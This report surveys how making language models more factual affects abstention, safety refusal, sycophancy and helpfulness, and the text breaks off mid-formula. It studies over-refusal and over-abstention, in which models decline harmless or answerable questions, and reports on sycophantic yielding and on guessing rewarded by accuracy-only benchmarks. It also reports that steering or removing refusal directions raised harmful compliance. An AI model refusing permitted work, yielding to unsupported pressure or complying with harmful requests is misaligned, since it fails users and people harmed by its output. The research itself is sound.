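# How Making Language Models More Factual Changes Refusal, Sycophancy and Helpfulness

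## The interventions and the behaviours they may disturb

Developers have several ways to make language models produce fewer false statements, and each can also change other behaviours. The plainest example is training a model to say "I don't know". The developer asks the model a set of questions, keeps its correct answers, replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know", and trains the model further on the result. The model then makes fewer false statements, but it also stops answering some questions it used to get right. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 45.05% to 28.57% after this kind of training.

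A *factuality intervention* is any change to a model or its inputs intended to reduce false statements. Anyone deciding whether to adopt one needs to know what else it changes, so we first need to name the behaviours it could affect.

The false statements are usually called *hallucinations*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines them as plausible but false statements that a model generates. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Part of the cause is that a model first learns by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they have no pattern from which to predict a stranger's birthday. OpenAI also blames benchmarks that count only right answers, because guessing a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance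 of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" has none.

Hallucinations have different causes, and a remedy for one kind may not work on another. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases: the training text contained the right fact but the model failed to produce it, the text was wrong or the model took it out of context, or the text did not cover the subject. A retrieved document can supply a fact the model never saw, whereas adjusting the model's internals to favour true statements can at best help it produce a fact it already holds.

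### Four families of intervention

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a target response, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each word of the target more probable. Abstention training is supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" among the targets. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can write the rule to score abstaining above a wrong guess or, for long answers such as biographies, to reward a high share of true statements.

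Retrieval gives the model new information without changing its weights. A search system finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model draws on them when it answers. This also gives the model a new reason to abstain, since the documents may not contain the answer.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a decoding rule chooses one. The simplest rule always chooses the most likely token, while others draw one at random according to the probabilities. A decoder built for factuality changes the probabilities before it chooses, for example by boosting tokens that gain probability between the earlier and later layers of the network.

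Activation steering works further inside. At each layer the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, start from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a fictional title. They average the activations over the unanswerable prompts, subtract the average over the answerable ones, and scale the difference to length one. The result is a direction $\hat{r}$. While the model is running, they replace the activations $x$ at a chosen layer with

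$$x' = x + m\,\hat{r}$$

where a positive $m$ should make the model abstain more and a negative $m$ should make it abstain less. To steer towards truthfulness, a developer would contrast true answers with false ones instead.

### The behaviours

*Abstention* means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or evidence. For example, a user asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, and the model replies that it doesn't know. *Over-abstention* means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly. For example, a model that named Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* before its abstention training now says that it doesn't know who wrote the book.

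*Safety refusal* means declining a request because fulfilling it would be harmful or against policy. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked a model with conventional safety training "How do I blow up a house?", and it apologised and declined. It also declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, which is an example of *over-refusal*, refusing a harmless request on safety grounds. *Harmful compliance* is fulfilling a request that the model should have refused, such as by giving instructions for destroying the house. Papers often report it as "attack success rate".

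Researchers use "over-refusal" for two different failures. Zhu and colleagues use it for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question, as do An, Lou and colleagues (2026) in *Purging the Gray Zone*. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use it for rejecting prompts that merely look dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. A paper that reports lower over-refusal may therefore have tested only trivia questions or only safety prompts. From here on, this report uses *over-refusal* only for the safety failure and *over-abstention* for the knowledge failure, whatever term the original paper used. "Abstention" also varies in meaning, as Itai and colleagues extend it to safety refusals and to replies that ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question.

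Even in the safety sense, what counts as harmless is a matter of judgement. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines requests for help in evading unjust or absurd rules. These requests involve real rule-breaking, so tests made up of plainly safe prompts leave them out.

*Hedging* means giving an answer in words that express doubt, for example replying "Most likely red" when asked what colour an object is. The labelling rules in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) count this as an answer, which seems right, since it makes a claim that can be checked. *Premise denial* means asserting without support that something named in the question does not exist. For example, a user asks when a minor but real painter was born, and the model replies that there was no such painter. This reply can look like caution, but it is a new hallucination, whereas an abstention would have been honest.

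*Calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence and how often its answers are right. If a user asks a model to name the capital of Kazakhstan and give its confidence as a percentage, it might reply "Astana, 80%". That reply alone can't show whether 80% was the right figure, but the model is calibrated at that level if about 80% of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The model may state its confidence, as here, or researchers may measure it from the model's probabilities.

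*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes *sycophancy* as putting agreement with the user above independent judgment. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) defines the factual form as abandoning a correct, verifiable answer under social pressure. If a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the user replies "I don't think so" without offering evidence, and the model switches to Sydney, that is *unsupported yielding*. *Warranted updating* means changing an answer in response to good evidence, as when a model names a company's former chief executive and corrects the name after the user pastes in the announcement of a successor. A test that measures only unsupported yielding would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers.

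*Helpfulness* is the loosest of these terms. It ordinarily means giving people what they asked for, correctly and in enough detail to use. For example, a user who asks how to descale a kettle gets the quantities and the steps. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's published rules for its models, makes following instructions the default, except in categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion". Abstention research often uses a narrower definition. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a model as helpful when it correctly answers questions within its knowledge, and as truthful when it abstains on the rest. A model could meet both criteria perfectly and still give less detailed instructions than it did before.

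### Why side effects might occur

Some of these changes are a price that the developer chose to pay. Abstention training aims at fewer answers, so fewer answers are an intended cost, and sometimes a cheap one. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One abstained on 52% of them and the other on 1%. The cautious model got 22% right against 24%, and 26% wrong against 75%. (These are different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one intervention.)

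An unintended drawback is a change in a behaviour that nobody targeted. Mahmoud and colleagues found that editing a model's internals to make its answers more truthful also made it comply with harmful requests more often. Over-abstention falls between the two kinds of drawback, because a developer who wants a model to give fewer answers expects to lose some correct ones but may never have decided how many.

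Three hypotheses could explain the side effects, and more than one may hold for the same intervention.

The **threshold hypothesis** is that the intervention may only move the threshold for answering. If a model answers whenever some internal measure of confidence passes a set level, raising that level removes wrong answers but also right ones, and the model gets no better at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions, distinguishes *discrimination*, which is how well the decisions separate the two kinds of case, from the *criterion*, which is how strongly they lean one way overall. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back from tasks they should not carry out, found an example in two generations of DeepSeek models, where discrimination barely changed (1.27 to 1.32) while the criterion moved from 0.49 to 0.76, towards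 acting.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on questions for which they had chosen an "Unknown" option, this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So they could have answered many of these questions, but a third of the new answers were wrong, and a developer who most wants to avoid errors might still prefer the abstentions. If an intervention only raises the threshold for answering, it should reduce both right and wrong answers, and pressing the model to answer should recover many of the right ones.

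**The shared-representation hypothesis.** The behaviours may share internal representations, so an edit aimed at one may also change another. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that calls for abstention, one that calls for safety refusal, and an acceptable twin of each. They measured how the model's activations shift between each prompt and its twin. In all six models, the abstention and refusal shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the best-aligned layer (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The two shifts differ more clearly in the last layers, which appear to supply the reason for declining.

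Itai and colleagues found much weaker alignment, 0.19, in the small open model Qwen3-4B, but steering one behaviour still affected the other. In one case, they subtracted the safety-refusal direction and asked who played a made-up film character. The model had expressed uncertainty before the change, but afterwards it named an actress who does not exist.

There is good evidence on the other side. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that, across eleven models, the direction that marks a question as structurally unanswerable is almost at right angles to the safety-refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.087. The two findings may be compatible, because Son and colleagues kept only abstention and refusal prompts that all their models declined, whereas the eleven-model study saw essentially no outright refusals. The overlap may therefore come more from the act of declining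 than from recognising that a question has no answer. Partial overlap would also fit *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), where removing a safety-derived direction made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on non-safety categories such as incomplete requests.

Overlap does not predict which way a side effect will go. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) damped a tiny set of neurons whose activity predicts hallucination, and generally saw less sycophancy and less harmful compliance. Mahmoud and colleagues saw harmful compliance rise. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict hallucination, but most of those they identified had close correlates elsewhere in the network. Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy on trivia questions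 by only 2.4 percentage points. A check on safety behaviour has to allow for changes in either direction.

The **learned-style hypothesis** is that a model learns the manner of writing in its training examples as well as the facts. Kim and Kim trained models on the same safety examples with and without the stock apology at the start. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts when trained with the apology, and 71% when trained with only the reasons for refusing. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% or below on the two main safety tests. "I don't know" is also a stock phrase, so abstention training might spread it in the same way, though this is an argument by analogy.

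Lu and colleagues propose that training a model to give a response to one prompt makes it more likely to give that response to another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the two prompts affect the model's weights. Early in their safety training, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10%.

Researchers can easily be too quick to blame the style of the training replies for a side effect of fine-tuning. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) used training replies that GPT-4o had rewritten for warmth, under instructions to preserve the facts. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes the explanation in that title and adds a comparison model trained on the same conversations without the rewriting. Factuality training needs a similar control, because fine-tuning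 can weaken safety even when the data are benign, as *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* notes from earlier work. A developer could also train two copies of a model on the same facts in different wording. If only one copy shows the side effect, the wording is the likely cause.

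## Label every answer before comparing models

Suppose a model is asked 100 factual questions. It gets 55 right and 43 wrong, and abstains on 2. After abstention training, it gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 40. The training looks harmful if we measure accuracy, which fell from 55% to 45%, but very successful if we measure wrong answers, which fell by almost two-thirds. Neither figure shows that the model has stopped giving 10 answers it used to get right.

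To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that training changed 10 right answers and 28 wrong ones to "I don't know" and changed nothing else. Real training also turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, so an evaluator needs a label for every reply before and after training, as well as the totals.

### The labels

Take the question "In what year did the painter Gwen John die?" The answer is 1939.

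| Label | Example reply | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "1939." | Right answer |
| Wrong | "1942." | Wrong answer |
| Abstained | "I don't know when she died." | Abstention |
| Premise denial | "There was no painter called Gwen John." | Wrong answer, with its own subtotal |
| Safety refusal | "I can't share personal details about individuals." | Separate from abstention (here it is an over-refusal) |
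| Mixed | "I have no reliable information about her, but she died in 1942." | Grade the answer inside it, and flag the reply |

A hedged reply such as "Probably 1939" counts as correct when the answer is 1939. "The late 1930s" is harder to label. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions, has a "partially correct" label for such replies. For example, "25" is partially correct if the reference answer is 24.8 and the question asks for one decimal place. An evaluator could instead count these replies as right or wrong, but should choose before seeing the results.

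Premise denial needs some care, because the same words would be a good reply to a question about an invented painter. The grader has to know which questions have false premises. (The section on retrieval reports how often models deny true ones.)

The reason for declining matters too. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three image-reading models 900 questions that the accompanying pictures could not answer. They separated attempted answers from refusals that cited missing evidence, refusals on safety grounds and refusals with no clear reason. In one test, they put an irrelevant safety instruction before each question. The label changed for 21.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies, but its total refusal rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points, because 7.9% of replies went from refusing to answering and 6.3% went the other way. Another 7.6% were still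 refusals but gave a different kind of reason.

Replies that combine refusal language with an attempt to answer can distort the totals badly. Suresh and colleagues trained the small model InternVL3-2B on pairs of better and worse replies, using a method called ORPO. Its refusal rate on the unanswerable questions rose from 13.9% to 83.9%, and to 99.1% when the prompt also told it to refuse if the evidence was insufficient. Up to 33.2% of the trained model's replies were mixed, compared with at most 1.8% before training. Refusals rose even when the researchers excluded the mixed replies. But a reply such as "I can't tell from this picture, but it's probably his brother" still gives the user an unsupported claim.

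Suppose 10 of the 40 abstentions in the 100-question example were mixed replies, 8 with a wrong answer and 2 with a right one. The trained model would then have 23 wrong answers instead of 15. A grader that searches for stock phrases could easily miss the additional wrong answers. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, detects refusals by matching common expressions of abstention. A reply that opened with one of these expressions and then gave the wrong dose could be left out of the hallucination count.

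### Rates and their denominators

Let $c$ be the number of right answers, $w$ the number of wrong answers and $a$ the number of abstentions. *Selective accuracy* is the share of attempted answers that are correct:

$$\text{selective accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+w}$$

In our example it rises from 55/98, or 56%, to 45/60, or 75%. These percentages describe different sets of questions, because the trained model attempted 38 fewer. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations in Multimodal Systems through Retrieval-Augmented Reliability-Aware Inference* (2026), which tests a system that can withhold unreliable image labels, therefore reports error rates together with *coverage*, the share of questions attempted. In the example, coverage falls from 98% to 60%.

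Papers use "hallucination rate" for at least three quantities. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, divide wrong answers by all questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about people, places and other entities, excludes abstentions from the denominator of its main rate. Jackson and colleagues divide by the questions the model did not get fully right, so their rate estimates how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer. All three rates fall in the example, but by very different amounts.

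| Wrong answers as a share of | Formula | Before | After | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | $w/(c+w+a)$ | 43% | 15% | Wei and colleagues |
| Attempted answers | $w/(c+w)$ | 44% | 25% | *KGHaluBench* |
| Questions not answered correctly | $w/(w+a)$ | 96% | 27% | Jackson and colleagues |

Jackson and colleagues calculate the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy on their benchmark and a hallucination rate of 26%. The 26% applies to the other 84% of questions, so the model answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which is more than it answered correctly. Readers could easily misread the 26% as meaning that 74% of its answers were right. The simplest way to prevent this is to publish the counts, so that readers can work out any of these rates.

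*Over-abstention* needs a set of questions that the model should have answered. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, calculate it as

$$\text{over-abstention rate}=\frac{\text{abstentions on questions it should have answered}}{\text{all questions it should have answered}}$$

If the 55 formerly right answers define that set, the rate after training is 10/55, or 18%.

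The *Brier score* measures the quality of a model's confidence figures. For $n$ answers,

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence attached to answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A right answer given with 80% confidence adds $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$ to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.64. A model that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

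An abstention contains no answer to attach a confidence to, and Zhou and colleagues leave abstentions out when they compare ways of measuring confidence. That is reasonable within one model but can mislead when comparing a model before and after training. Suppose the model in the example attaches 70% confidence to every answer, so its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score still improves from 0.27 to 0.19, because most of the answers that training removed were wrong. On the 60 questions that both versions attempted, the score is 0.19 both times, so a fair comparison should include that common set.

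A model can have a good confidence score and still make many false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model could be wrong every time and still be perfectly calibrated if it attached 0% confidence to every answer.

### Comparing the model with random abstention

Any model can reduce its wrong answers by answering less often, so the useful question is which answers it gives up. The trained model in the example abstained on 38 of the 98 questions it used to attempt. Choosing those 38 at random would, on average, have removed right and wrong answers in the proportions in which they occurred:

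$$38\times\frac{55}{98}\approx 21\ \text{right},\qquad 38\times\frac{43}{98}\approx 17\ \text{wrong}$$

Selective accuracy would have stayed at 56%. The trained model lost only 10 right answers and removed 28 wrong ones, so it abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

This shows that the abstentions are informed, but not that training made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The untrained model may have had an equally good internal signal of doubt and answered anyway. To check, an evaluator can rank the untrained model's 98 answers by confidence and discard the 38 least confident. If that also removes about 10 right answers, training probably just moved the threshold for answering, and a simple confidence cut-off would have achieved the same result. If it removes 15, the trained model has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong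 ones.

Some interventions leave a model no better than chance at choosing which questions to abstain on. Zhou and colleagues applied R-tuning, a form of the abstention training described earlier, to Qwen-2.5-7B and tested it on factual questions without retrieved documents. The model's overall score, which counts both right answers and justified abstentions, rose from 42.7% to 45.7%. But over-abstention rose from zero to 10.5%, and selective accuracy fell from 41.1% to 39.5%.

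Those rates imply that right answers fell from about 40 to 32 per 100 questions, and wrong answers from about 57 to 49. Random abstention at the same rate would have lost about 7 right answers and removed about 10 wrong ones, a slightly better result. Training may also have changed some answers, so abstention may not explain the whole loss of right answers. A variant trained with irrelevant documents in its prompts gave about as many wrong answers, 49 per 100, but kept right answers at 40. An evaluator who compared only wrong answers would have had no reason to prefer that variant.

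### When abstaining is worth it

Whether 10 right answers are a fair price for removing 28 wrong ones depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. Give a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from giving it is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)(-L)=p-L(1-p)$$

Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer when this is positive. Rearranging gives

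$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains ($L=1$), the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is 75% for $L=3$ and 90% for $L=9$. The formula assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated. If a model's confidence is 90% but it is right 60% of the time, a penalty between 1.5 and 9 puts the threshold between 60% and 90%, so the model will answer when it should abstain.

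In the example, the untrained model scores $55-43L$ and the trained model $45-15L$. The trained model is ahead when $28L>10$, or $L$ above about 0.36. At that penalty the threshold for answering is 26%, which is also the share of the 38 withdrawn answers that were right (10 out of 38). The two match because withdrawing a batch of answers raises the score exactly when the share that were right is below the threshold. Randomly chosen answers would have been right 56% of the time, so withdrawing them would raise the score only if $L$ exceeded about 1.28.

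No single value of $L$ suits every use. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little damage, with a hallucination about how much weight a lift can carry. A developer who can't settle on a value can still calculate the break-even value and judge whether a wrong answer in the product warrants a higher one.

A penalty also doesn't remove the need to report coverage. Jackson and colleagues rank models by an index that sets $L=1$, subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When they published it, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and come fourth. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, but a developer who trained a model to maximize this index alone could end up with one that abstains on nearly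 all of them.

### Why accuracy-only scores reward guessing

Scoring by accuracy alone amounts to setting $L=0$, which lowers the threshold to zero, as in the birthday example in the introduction. In the 2025 preprint that accompanied OpenAI's article on hallucination, Kalai and his co-authors prove more generally that abstaining can never earn the best expected score on a question if at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. The proof is trivial, as they acknowledge, but the result matters in practice because developers use accuracy scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, and at each choice they may favour a version that guesses.

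Of ten widely used benchmarks checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention might earn 3 or 4 points as an unhelpful reply, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

An experiment in the 2026 paper shows that a useful factuality intervention can lower accuracy. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. But with a penalty of $L=1$ for each wrong answer, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that, per 100 questions, the method removed about 7 right answers and about 30 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro,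 Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. Across all four models, the penalty above which the method improved the score was between roughly 0.2 and 0.5.

The introduction's OpenAI comparison is another example. It compared the cautious GPT-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini, both from 2025 and long since superseded. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, but GPT-5-thinking-mini had higher selective accuracy, at 46% compared with 24%.

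That comparison can't show whether the cautious model had less knowledge or just answered fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues later tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini with the usual prompt and again with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, usual prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
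| o4-mini, usual prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini got slightly more questions right, so its lower accuracy under the usual prompt came from abstaining. We can also use the two GPT-5-mini rows to compare its abstention with random abstention on real data. Per 100 questions, its usual behaviour produced about 6 fewer right answers and about 56 fewer wrong ones than guessing. Random abstention at the same rate would have removed about 14 right answers and 48 wrong ones. The model was therefore better than chance at choosing which questions to skip, but it still lost about a quarter of the answers it could get right by guessing.

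As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. (The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) In their tests, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than it would have scored by always abstaining.

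Real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that adjusts well to a stated penalty might still guess too freely in ordinary conversation. An evaluator should also test the prompts that the product will use.

### Deciding which questions the model should have answered

In the example, a question counted as one the model should have answered if the model had answered it correctly once before training. This is a weak test because the model may have guessed, or it may get the question right on only three tries out of ten and have happened to succeed on the one that counted. If the untrained model were run again, it would miss some of the 55 questions it got right the first time.

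Researchers therefore usually ask the untrained model each question many times. Zhou and colleagues draw 16 answers with some randomness, plus one in which the model always picks its most likely next token. They sort the questions into "highly known", "maybe known", "weakly known" and "unknown". The model should answer questions in the first two groups and abstain on the rest. Wei and colleagues draw 256 answers and call a question unknown only if all of them are wrong.

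These rules can give very different labels. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on any one try will produce at least one right answer in 256 tries about 92% of the time. The rule that Wei and colleagues use would therefore usually treat the question as known, though few people would call an abstention on it a loss. Lucky guesses can also make a question count as known. A model that picked birthdays at random would hit the right date at least once in 256 tries about half the time, and on a yes-or-no question it would be almost certain to succeed.

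Mistakes in the other direction come from wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) asks each question in several equivalent phrasings and counts the knowledge as accessible if at least one of them brings out a right answer. For a question $Q$ with a set of phrasings $V(Q)$, it records

$$\rho(Q)=\frac{\text{number of phrasings answered correctly}}{|V(Q)|}$$

A value near 0 means the model fails however the evaluator phrases the question, and a value near 1 means it reliably succeeds. For values in between, the label depends on which phrasing the evaluator chose. Sampling one phrasing 256 times doesn't solve this, because the model may fail on that phrasing every time and succeed on another.

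Zhou and colleagues accept that their labels are imperfect, and their table of outcomes includes wrong answers to questions the model "should answer" and right answers to questions it "should refuse". Retrieval makes the labels even less reliable, because a useful document can let the model answer a question it could not answer before. Zhou and colleagues kept the original labels when they added documents, and they warn readers to interpret the resulting refusal scores with caution.

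Keeping the share of right answers for each question is safer than immediately reducing it to "known" or "unknown". An evaluator can then calculate over-abstention twice, once for questions the untrained model got right in at least half of its tries and once for those it got right in at least nine out of ten. Abstaining may be sensible on a question the model used to get right half the time, if wrong answers are harmful, but it is much harder to defend on one the model almost always got right.

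## Check supervised abstention training for lost answers

To train a model to abstain, a developer must first label which of several thousand questions the model can't answer, and the model is then trained on any mistakes in those labels. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) developed the basic procedure in *R-Tuning*, and later papers still use it as a baseline.

### How R-Tuning works

In both versions of R-Tuning, the developer asks the untrained model each training question only once. The replacement version then uses an expression of ignorance as the target for every question the model got wrong, as described in the introduction. The main version keeps the reference answer as the target for every question, then adds a question about whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" where the model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong.

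The main version is safer for a developer worried about losing answers, because the model still answers and the developer can decide later how much confidence to require. The replacement version removes the answer, and most of the later work discussed here builds on that version.

The wording of the replacement also affects whether the model's reply is true. Zhang and colleagues used 16 expressions, including "It is not known" and "There is no right answer". After training, a model asked where Blaine Willenborg was born replied that it is not known. The reference answer is Miami, so the reply is false, whereas "I don't know" would have been true. A grader that counts both as abstentions will miss this error.

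Zhang and colleagues tested the replacement version on ParaRel, a set of questions such as which country a named politician is a citizen of. A copy of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the questions with their ordinary answers got 64 of every 100 right. The copy trained to abstain answered only 44 of every 100 and got 86% of those right, or about 38. Abstention training therefore produced about 26 fewer right answers than ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, and about 30 fewer wrong ones. The lost answers don't show up in a comparison with the untrained model, which also got 38 right.

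The paper also reports the untrained model's accuracy on the questions that the trained model attempted, so we can calculate over-abstention. The untrained model got 37.8 of every 100 questions right. The trained model attempted 31.9 of those and abstained on the other 5.9, or 16%. The same calculation gives 49% for subject areas left out of training.

This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. Part of the evidence is that R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of the questions in three test sets about false premises, invented concepts and other unanswerable matters. But every question in those sets was unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) used a benchmark with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The training variant that caught the most unanswerable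 questions also had the lowest precision, which means a larger share of its refusals were on questions it should have answered.

There is some evidence that the training does more than move the threshold for answering. In a variant of the main version, Zhang and colleagues labelled half of the questions "unsure" according to how much ten sampled answers disagreed. They compared it with an ordinary fine-tuned model whose confidence came from sampling ten answers at test time. The trained confidence gave a better ranking of right answers above wrong ones in all 12 comparisons. (Their measure, average precision, also rises when a model simply gets more answers right, so better discrimination may explain only part of the gain.)

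### Why training removes answers the model knew

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues proposed two causes of over-abstention in their paper on CRaFT, a method for choosing better training examples.

They call the first one static conflict, in which questions with similar activations carry opposite labels. For example, a model might have nearly identical activations for ten questions about capital cities but get six right and four wrong. If it can't distinguish the questions, the best it can learn in training is to give "I don't know" a probability of 40% on each, matching the proportion it got wrong. It may still answer the six correctly. But Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every answered one. If the training set keeps all four failures and only one of the six successes, the probability rises to 80%, and a model that always chooses its most likely reply will abstain on all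 ten.

Dynamic conflict arises because the model changes during training while the labels stay fixed. Suppose a developer asks a model which river flows through Kraków, and it answers "the Vistula" in three tries out of ten. The developer labels the question "I don't know". Training on other questions then makes the model better at recalling facts it half knew, and midway through training it would say "the Vistula" seven times out of ten. Because the label is still "I don't know", the rest of the training teaches the model to withhold an answer it now usually gets right.

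Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered well, a step they call rehearsal, and then retested it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, they measured correctness as the probability of the right letter, and it rose on 69% of the questions that had started below 0.5. I would be careful with that figure, because a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counts. On TriviaQA, they measured correctness as the share of ten sampled answers that were right, and the paper's counts imply that it rose on only 12% to 22.5% of the weak questions, depending on the amount of rehearsal.

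### What CRaFT and GRAIT change

CRaFT filters the training set twice. To address dynamic conflict, it first drops the questions the model answered wrongly if correctness on them rose or stayed level during rehearsal. It then keeps the correctly answered questions about which the model was most certain and the wrongly answered ones about which it was least certain. This separates the two groups more clearly and reduces static conflict. The developer then trains the original model on the remaining questions.

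Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, use gradients instead. An example's gradient describes how training on that example would change the model's weights. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient for teaching the reply "I don't know" to a failed question $x$. Let $\bar g_U$ be the average of such gradients over all failed questions, and $\bar g_K$ the average for teaching the same reply to questions the model got right. GRAIT keeps the failed questions for which $g(x)\cdot\bar g_U$ is largest, since these teach abstention most efficiently. It then gives each one a weight in training:

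$$\omega(x)\propto \exp\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot(\bar g_U-\bar g_K)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. An example gets more weight if it teaches the model to abstain on unknown questions without also teaching it to abstain on known ones.

Few examples produce one effect without the other (the correlation was 0.886), and the paper concludes that over-abstention can be reduced but not eliminated. Removing the weights, which are meant to reduce over-abstention, lowered GRAIT's right answers by only 0.3 to 1.7 per 100 across its eight comparisons, so they recover very few lost answers.

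Both papers report results for Llama-3-8B on MMLU. The last two columns show each model's score under the penalty formula from the previous section, with a penalty per wrong answer of half a point in the first column and about two points in the second.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Neither | Score at $L=0.5$ | Score at $L\approx2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 50.3 | 0.0 |
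| Plain relabelling | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 53.1 | 20.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 48.5 | 34.0 |
| GRAIT | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% | 47.0 | 36.4 |

Each newer method gives fewer right answers than the one before, which is surprising for methods meant to reduce over-abstention. In the CRaFT paper, CRaFT also gave fewer right answers than plain relabelling in seven of eight comparisons. After GRAIT, the model had lost about a quarter of its original right answers.

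The papers can still report an improvement because of their headline measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score. They define it with the areas of triangles, but it simplifies to

$$\text{THS}=c-\frac{c_0}{w_0}\,w$$

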